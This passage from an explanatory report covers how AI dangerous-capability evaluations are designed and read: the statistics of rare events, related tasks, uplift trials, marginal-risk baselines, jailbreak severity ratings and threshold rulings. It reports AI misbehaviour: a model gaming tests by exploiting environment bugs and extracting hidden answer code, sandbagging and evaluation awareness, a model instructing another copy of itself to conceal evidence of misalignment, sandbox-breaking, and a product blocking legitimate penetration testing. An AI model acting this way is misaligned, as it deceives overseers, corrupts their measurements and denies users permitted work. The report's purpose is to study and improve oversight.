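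The same calculation applies to a capability test that a model always fails. Opus 4.6 never completed "The Last Ones" in ten attempts. For so few attempts the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*, and it gives an upper bound of 26%. (The Wilson figure is slightly higher because that interval allows for error on both sides.)

Doctors have the same problem when they try a new treatment on a few patients and see no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, warn them not to conclude that the treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. Both questions apply to AI tests. Evaluators who read only the model's final report could miss an intrusion that the report left out, and 300 ten-minute jobs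 provide little evidence about what the model would do in a week-long job.

### Related tasks

The calculations so far assume that the results are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by building tasks in families, because making ten variants of one simulated network takes less work than designing ten networks. A model that gets into one variant will probably get into the others, so the later results add little information.

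Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much results in the same family rise and fall together. In Miller's example of MGSM, a test with the same school mathematics questions in many languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula. On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

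The size of the effect depends on how many tasks each family has and how similar they are. The standard formula for the "design effect", the factor by which the variance grows, is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of tasks per family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. If ρ is 0, variants are as informative as new tasks. If it is 1, they add nothing.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on school mathematics problems, using a small model. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When Qiu drew ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect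 of 7.7, so 100 such problems were worth about 13 independent ones. Even that estimate was somewhat too high, since the standard formula underestimated the growth in error by 13% to 21%, mainly because it ignores the effect of drawing from a limited pool of templates.

Tasks from a common source aren't always so similar. Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 software projects. A sample of 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Variants of one simulated network probably behave more like the mathematics templates, since a model that finds the weakness in one variant can exploit it in the others.

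The rule of three also gives too low an upper bound when tasks are related. If the 300 clean runs were 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the repeats always came out the same way, the evaluators would have only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the rate of intrusion would then be about 10% instead of 1%.

Evaluators can't correct the interval from the test results alone when they have very few families to compare. Qiu tried a common method that estimates the error by resampling whole projects. With tasks from two projects, the method's intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with tasks from one project they never did. "The Last Ones" is a single network, so repeated attempts can show how reliably a model breaks into it, but no number of attempts can show how much the success rate would change on another network.

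Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier tests of other models. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten previous systems were enough to predict the error for a typical new one. Evaluators of cyberattacks would need results from several networks to do the same.

### A score as a lower bound

Even an exact success rate would apply only to the model as the evaluators set it up. If they gave it poor tools, too few tokens or a confusing prompt, it may have scored below its true ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation. This error only lowers scores, so evaluators usually treat a capability score as a lower bound.

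Token limits provide the clearest measured examples. McFadyen and colleagues' 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from raising the limit without changing the model. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's performance on "The Last Ones" kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and that AISI expected more computing to improve it further. The 3 successes in 10 therefore depended partly on AISI's token budget. Sample sizes on AISI's graph also decrease beyond 10 million tokens, so the evidence is thinner at the budgets closest to what a well-funded attacker might use.

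Raising the token budget for each attempt doesn't help indefinitely. AISI calculates the average cost of a success at different budgets. This cost is high at low budgets because the model hardly ever succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go into attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error. AISI and Irregular, a security company, both found this pattern on difficult tasks. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice, but it doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, because a better scaffold might prevent the fatal error.

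Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power and weaker tools than its later users will have. They also note that small differences in prompts and implementation can change results a lot. This matters most for models with published weights. If somebody builds a better scaffold a year after release, the model becomes more capable than it was in the developer's tests, and the developer can't withdraw it.

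A lower bound still has to allow for chance. The earlier Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which supports a lower bound of about 11%, not 30%. The upper end of the interval, 60%, applies only to AISI's set-up, and better elicitation could raise the true success rate above that. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is safe.

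Errors in an evaluation can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. A model's score may be higher than its ability if it has seen the tasks in training or finds the answers without solving them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can make a result too high or too low, depending on what they are measuring.

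In a propensity test, awareness usually makes a model look safer than it is. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't suspect a test, recognises a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well in those, evaluators will observe

observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

For example, a model that enters the hospital's network in 5% of ordinary jobs but recognises 80% of tests would enter in only 1% of tests. If it recognised every test, the evaluators could watch 300 or even 3 million clean runs without learning anything about what it does outside tests. The rule of three would still give them a low upper bound, but only on how often the model enters the network during tests.

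Evaluators could correct for this if they knew *a*, but it is hard to measure. They can count remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but this gives only a minimum for *a*, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Sandbagging and under-elicitation both lower the score, and it can be impossible to tell from the score alone which one occurred. Better tools should raise an under-elicited score, while a model that is sandbagging might continue to underperform. Awareness of being tested can also raise the score, if the model works out how the evaluators score the test and aims for the score instead of the task.

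In a recent example, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but published no rate for either. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR found this partly reassuring. The bad behaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

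This reasoning makes sense for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it means a clean record from a later model could be a good or a bad sign. METR says evaluators can't tell which from traditional pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. They would have to know, for instance, whether training had removed the behaviour or only taught the model to hide it.

### One model and three time horizons

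METR mainly aimed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR therefore had to decide how to score those attempts. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, under three scoring rules.

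| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the standard scoring rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Changing the rule raises the estimate to 270 hours, far outside that interval. The interval reflects only sampling error under the standard rule, so it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of rule.

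The choice also changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a figure of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Each rule biases the result differently. Scoring cheating as failure, like counting refusals as inability, can make a model look too weak, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks. Long tasks are the most informative ones for a model this capable, so without that data the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

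METR's standard rule is sensible for tracking whether models can do ordinary software work as people ask them to, but it is less suitable for judging the danger of a cyberattack. A model that finds an unexpected way around the limits of its test environment has shown some of the skill an attacker wants, even if it fails the task. Evaluators measuring that danger should examine cheating attempts separately instead of combining them with other results in one score.

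METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it also says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

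### Whether the test stands for the danger

The remaining doubt is about validity, which is how well a test measures what evaluators want to know. If a model completed "The Last Ones" in all 1,000 attempts, its true success rate would be above 99.7%, by the rule of three applied to failures. Evaluators would know its success rate on that simulated network almost exactly, but they wouldn't know how often it could take over a hospital's network.

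The simulated network has no active defenders, so the test probably overstates how dangerous the model would be against a well-defended target. AISI is building practice networks with defenders, which would allow a direct check. If a model's success rate fell from 60% to 5% when defenders were present, evaluators could estimate how much the older test exaggerated the danger. If the rate hardly changed, they could rely more on the older results.

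A test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Ziosi and colleagues note that most assessments examine one model in isolation, not several agents working together. Real attackers can also use their own knowledge when the model gets stuck, so a model that stalls after step 22 of 32 may still be enough for one who knows how to do step 23.

More realistic tests would reduce these errors, but they are slow and expensive, and some create security risks. They often need many qualified people. Ziosi and colleagues found that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants were still uncommon beyond basic red-teaming.

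## Uplift and marginal risk

A model can give accurate information about a dangerous task without being much help to people who want to carry it out, because experts may not need the information and beginners may not be able to follow it. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance on a harmful task, by comparing how well they do with and without it.

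To test the flaw-finding model, researchers could recruit 200 beginners and ask them all to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Half would be chosen at random to use the model, because volunteers might already be better with computers. The other half would still have search engines and textbooks, as a real attacker does.

### Difference and ratio

Researchers can express the result in two ways. If a share *p₀* of people succeed without the model and a share *p₁* succeed with it, then

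absolute uplift = *p₁* − *p₀*

relative uplift = *p₁* / *p₀*

These can give opposite impressions of the same model, as two invented results show.

| Task | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a well-defended hospital | 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point | 2 |
| Breaking into a badly defended one | 40% | 41% | 1 percentage point | 1.025 |

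The ratio suggests that the model is a serious danger to the well-defended hospital and almost irrelevant to the other. The difference suggests that it is equally dangerous to both, because it would lead to ten more successful attacks for every thousand people who attacked either hospital.

The difference in success rates is easier to connect to harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. But it doesn't carry over well from a trial to the outside world. Suppose only one beginner in 10,000 would succeed against a real hospital without a model. Doubling that rate gives two in 10,000, which is believable. Adding one percentage point gives 101 in 10,000, roughly a hundredfold increase that nobody observed in the trial. A ratio usually carries over better, although using it still assumes that the model would help by the same factor in both places.

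Ratios are unreliable when very few people succeed. If one of 100 people succeeds without the model and two of 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 2, but one more lucky success without the model would have reduced it to 1. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Most public studies of uplift in biology have asked people to plan or look things up rather than do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised, preregistered trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory over eight weeks. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

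The participants were mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. The models were the best available in mid-2025, and their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

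The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

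Far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

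They therefore ran a further analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model is right. The interval's upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. The analysis was post hoc (not planned in advance), so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint.

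Other results point the same way. On cell culture, 68.8% of people who could use models succeeded, against 55.3% of those who couldn't, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on all but one, which was the last and most important step of its task.

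### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, a gain of 15 percentage points. The method based on Wilson intervals gives a range for the difference in success rates from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the ratio of success rates with and without a model. The interval for the primary endpoint includes a ratio of 2.6, so models could have more than doubled the chance of completing the core tasks. The ratio matters because a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. That attacker's success rate without a model would be lower than 6.6%, and the ratio would then be the better guide to what a model adds.

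Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest. They note that there is no consensus on whether a ratio of 1.4 counts as "meaningful" assistance, the word used in OpenAI's threshold, and the trial can't settle this.

The result also applies only to the people and models tested. It provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can more easily notice when a model is wrong. The novices may also have underused the models, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have changed much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since later models and better tools could help more.

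The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main endpoint in advance, which left them little room to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### At a computer instead of a bench

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. They used eight sets of biology questions and problems and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

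The study was smaller than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each. Some participants found the exact questions from two public tests online. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

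Both studies used some of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't be the main reason for the gap. The results are hard to compare directly because one study measured correct answers and the other measured completed laboratory work. Even so, the gap suggests that a developer who finds a fourfold uplift on written questions shouldn't assume a similar uplift in laboratory work, which depends on things that are hard to convey in text, such as how healthy cells look and how steady a hand has to be.

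Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were discarding or misusing some of the models' help. If people learn to use models better, uplift could rise without any new model.

### Uplift in cyberattacks

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a newer randomised trial on hacking, conducted for the UK AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, had different skill levels and attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

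In a follow-up published in June 2026, RAND describes the uplift it had found as statistically insignificant. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody succeeded at the harder challenges. As in the biology trial, the lack of a significant result does not rule out a moderate effect. A trial with 78 people in each group and one result per person has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%.

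The follow-up tested AI agents available in April 2026 and compared them with people. It concluded that the agents made offensive cyber skills much more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. So within six months of the trial's end, RAND no longer considered the trial's result a good description of what AI could offer an attacker.

Agents also make uplift depend less on the user's skill. A beginner who asks a chatbot for hacking advice has to understand it, type the commands and notice what went wrong, whereas an agent given a target does most of this itself. If beginners succeed 2% of the time alone and the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the uplift could approach 28 percentage points. A capability test of an agent can therefore be a fair substitute for an uplift trial in hacking, but it is a poor substitute in biology as long as somebody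 has to do the laboratory work by hand.

### From uplift to marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model improves the success of people who are already attempting a task. Marginal risk, a broader measure, is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under a stated baseline. It also depends on how many people try, which an uplift trial can't measure because the researchers tell every participant to try.

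Suppose 100 beginners a year try to hack hospitals and 1% succeed. If a model raises the success rate to 2%, there will be one extra successful attack a year. But if the model also makes hacking look easy enough to tempt another 50 people, there will be 150 attempts and three successes. The marginal effect is then two extra successful attacks a year, twice the increase from uplift alone. Assessors therefore use uplift as one of several inputs when they estimate damage.

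The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines that assessors use, including earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The table uses invented numbers to compare a new model with each of these three baselines and with a baseline of no AI. It assumes that 10% of beginners' attacks on hospitals would succeed with the new model.

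| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| The world of 2023, with the models of that year | 3% | 7 points |
| The developer's previous model | 8% | 2 points |
| The best model a competitor already offers | 9.5% | 0.5 points |

A developer could truthfully describe this model as adding eight points of risk or half a point, depending on the baseline. The laboratory trial used the first baseline, since its control group had no language models. AISI used the third in 2024, when it compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version.

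Companies don't always make clear what they compare a model with. In its February 2025 framework, Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", with internet search as the example. This wording leaves unclear whether another company's model counts as an existing tool. Microsoft's framework from the same month is more definite, because it compares a model with currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

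### Small steps and a large total

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen argue that with post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

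Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 1% a year before AI. Developers agree not to release any model that adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. They then release ten models, each of which adds 0.4 points.

| | Added by this release | Chance of a catastrophe per year | Increase since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 1.0% | – |
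| First release | 0.4 points | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| Second release | 0.4 points | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| Fifth release | 0.4 points | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| Tenth release | 0.4 points | 5.0% | 4.0 points |

Every release stays within the limit, but the yearly risk has risen from 1% to 5%. If it stayed at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 40%, compared with 10% before AI. If the developers had applied the same limit to a pre-AI baseline, they would have stopped at the second release.

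A limit on the ratio would have the same problem. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by 10%, twenty releases can raise it to almost seven times its original level.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, share more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They don't conclude that developers should give up post-AI baselines. Reducing the total risk is the hardest recommendation to follow, because in the example no single developer caused it or can reduce it alone.

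### What one decision changes

There is still a good argument for measuring marginal risk, because a developer deciding whether to release a model controls only that release. If anyone can already download a model that finds flaws equally well, withholding another one hardly hinders attackers. A post-AI baseline accounts for the models already available, so it isolates the effect of the developer's decision.

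Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances to measure absolute risk well, but assessors can often tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The organisation may not know how often either one is right, because the true outcomes arrive late or never, but it can still compare the two.

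European transport regulation has a principle of this kind called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway installing new signalling can compare it with the best signalling in use, without first deciding how many deaths a year would be acceptable.

Unlike the developers' rule in the example, GAMAB allows no increase in danger. If the new signalling is safer than the old, it becomes the standard for the next system, so the danger cannot rise. Under the developers' rule, each slightly more dangerous model becomes the baseline for the next, so the danger can only rise or stay level.

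Railways usually remove the old signalling when they install the new, so GAMAB's comparison between the two captures nearly all of the change in risk. A new AI model often joins the existing ones instead, so comparing it with an older model leaves out any risk the older one still poses. Even on railways, the principle doesn't fix the total number of accidents, since running twice as many equally safe trains can still mean twice as many accidents.

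### A competitor's model as the baseline

According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions on these grounds only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. A year later, it had widened the exception to cover any competitor that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

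Before a company can weaken its safeguards on the basis of a competitor's model, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the change won't meaningfully raise total risk. The first two are difficult to establish because competitors keep much of the relevant information private. The third depends on the kind of harm.

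For deliberate misuse, three conditions have to hold: attackers know about the competitor's model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker might know only the more famous model, or might use one model to find a flaw and the other to write code that exploits it.

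A new model can add to the harm from accidents even if an existing model has the same fault. If a model's bad medical advice injures one user in a million, a second model with the same fault and ten million additional users will injure about ten more people. The only users who don't add to the total are those who would otherwise have asked the first model.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the concept altogether and compares AI developers to laboratories that experiment on dangerous pathogens. If five laboratories each had such poor security that they had a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one would do so in a given month would be 4.9%. Closing one laboratory would reduce that to 3.9%, so each laboratory's marginal risk would still be almost a percentage point. A director who claimed that the other four made it negligible would have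 calculated it wrongly, so this example is an objection to careless use of marginal risk more than to the concept.

A reply to the post gives a case that is harder to answer. Suppose three developers each independently have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the risk would still be 96%. Each developer could therefore correctly report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, but the three figures would add up to only 9.6 points, less than a tenth of the total risk.

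Courts have dealt with the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure there. Some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the illness.

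### A rating whose zero point moves

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scoring system with a built-in post-AI baseline. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and the framework rates how serious a jailbreak is for cybersecurity on four scales, each from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the scales. Business Standard reports that the Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December.

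| Scale | Part of the rating | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models or tools offer | The model can do about as much as it could with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
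| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort, and the model does the rest |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both the minimum and maximum rating. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability can't get a serious rating, even if anybody can find and use it.

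Suppose someone finds a jailbreak for the flaw-finding model in 2026, when no public tool can find the same flaws. The jailbreak might score 2 for capability gain. By 2028, a model that anyone can download finds those flaws just as well. The same jailbreak then scores 0, although it still works and exposes the same weaknesses in the same hospitals. The risk to patients has probably gone up, since attackers no longer need a jailbreak.

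This is a sensible way for a security team with twenty jailbreaks to fix to score them, because the team should start with those that give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework for jailbreaks in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that that draft also measured them against a baseline that changes over time.

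Capability-gain scores can't be read as a record of how danger changes over time, because they are measured against public tools, which also change. If a developer's average score fell from 2 to 1 in two years, its safeguards might have improved, or public tools might have become more dangerous. To find out which, the developer would have to rescore the later jailbreaks against the public tools of two years earlier.

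## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

A company deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold often has conflicting evidence. The model may have completed a simulated attack three times in ten, the uplift trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, and experts may disagree about how to interpret both results. The company still has to answer yes or no, because its safeguards depend on the answer.

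### Ruling in and ruling out

Evaluators rule a capability in if the evidence shows that the model has it, and out if the evidence shows that the model lacks it. Often the evidence shows neither. If the company applies the safeguards for that capability anyway, it has made a precautionary ruling.

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model sets the threshold at breaking into a well-defended test network in at least half of all attempts, and tests the model ten times.

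| Successes | Wilson 95% interval | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% | The model is below the threshold, if the test brought out its full ability |
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% | The model could be on either side |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | The model is above the threshold, if it didn't cheat |

Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold usually takes more work than showing that it has, because the developer has to exclude poor tools, refusals and sandbagging as explanations for the model's failures. Developers can save effort by starting with a test much easier than the threshold, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail harder tests too. If a model passes the easy tests but fails some of the hard ones, developers may treat it as having crossed the threshold as a precaution.

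A policy can also determine which side has to prove its case. In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. People who wanted the lighter safeguards therefore had to rule the capability out. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, put less weight on these yes-or-no rulings and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.)

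### What each mistake costs

A company can raise a false alarm by applying safeguards to a model that lacks the capability, or it can miss a capability that the model has.

False alarms mostly affect people doing legitimate work. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A hospital's own technicians would want to do this. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 with equally robust safeguards, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

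Missing a crossed threshold can do far more harm than a false alarm, because attackers may use the model before anyone notices the mistake, and the developer can't correct it once the weights are public.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Applying the safeguards costs less on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, so when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

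If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever *p*, the probability that the model has the capability, is above 1%. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability may therefore be right to add safeguards even if it thinks the model probably lacks that capability.

The argument for precaution is weaker when the safeguard has serious downsides, such as withholding a model that hospitals need for their own defence. It also requires a developer to be clear about what evidence would have been enough to rule the capability out, since nobody can exclude a danger completely. Precaution also makes a company's decision to put a model at a dangerous level less informative, because outsiders can't tell whether the company found the capability or only failed to rule it out.

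### Rulings on biology

Anthropic made the first well-known precautionary ruling when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It said that it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model's system card as reporting "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which include protection against theft of the weights and against universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on many topics at once.

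OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, whose models included Opus 4, found no significant uplift. That doesn't make the two rulings mistakes, because the trial couldn't exclude a large uplift and neither company had the results when it had to decide.

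Anthropic's language about the lower of its two biology thresholds, CB-1, has since become firmer. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model has them. The change in wording suggests that Anthropic had moved from assuming these capabilities as a precaution to concluding that they were present.

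On CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic has answered no every time, though rarely with much confidence.

- **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** The model lacked open-ended scientific reasoning and was poor at sorting good hypotheses from bad ones, according to *Overview*, from the same online summary of the system card.
- **Claude Mythos 5, June 2026.** Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
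- **Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026.** The model fell short of replacing the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty".
- **Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026.** Anthropic again ruled that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.
- **Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026.** Anthropic again ruled that the model was below CB-2, after an exercise with teams of experts.

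The evidence from the last of these is mixed. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report on any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

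The model was clearly useful to experts, so the ruling depended on the model's poor judgement. thezvi agrees with the ruling but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because if feasibility is the criterion, Anthropic could name a score in advance and outsiders could check whether it kept to that score.

The standard of proof also seems to have changed. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could not clearly rule out a capability. In 2026, it declined to declare that CB-2 had been reached, even though it called its own judgement unclear. Wrongly concluding that a threshold has not been crossed does less harm now than in 2025, because Fable already has strong biology safeguards. However, the vetted organisations that use Mythos work with looser ones.

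### Astra and the Critical level

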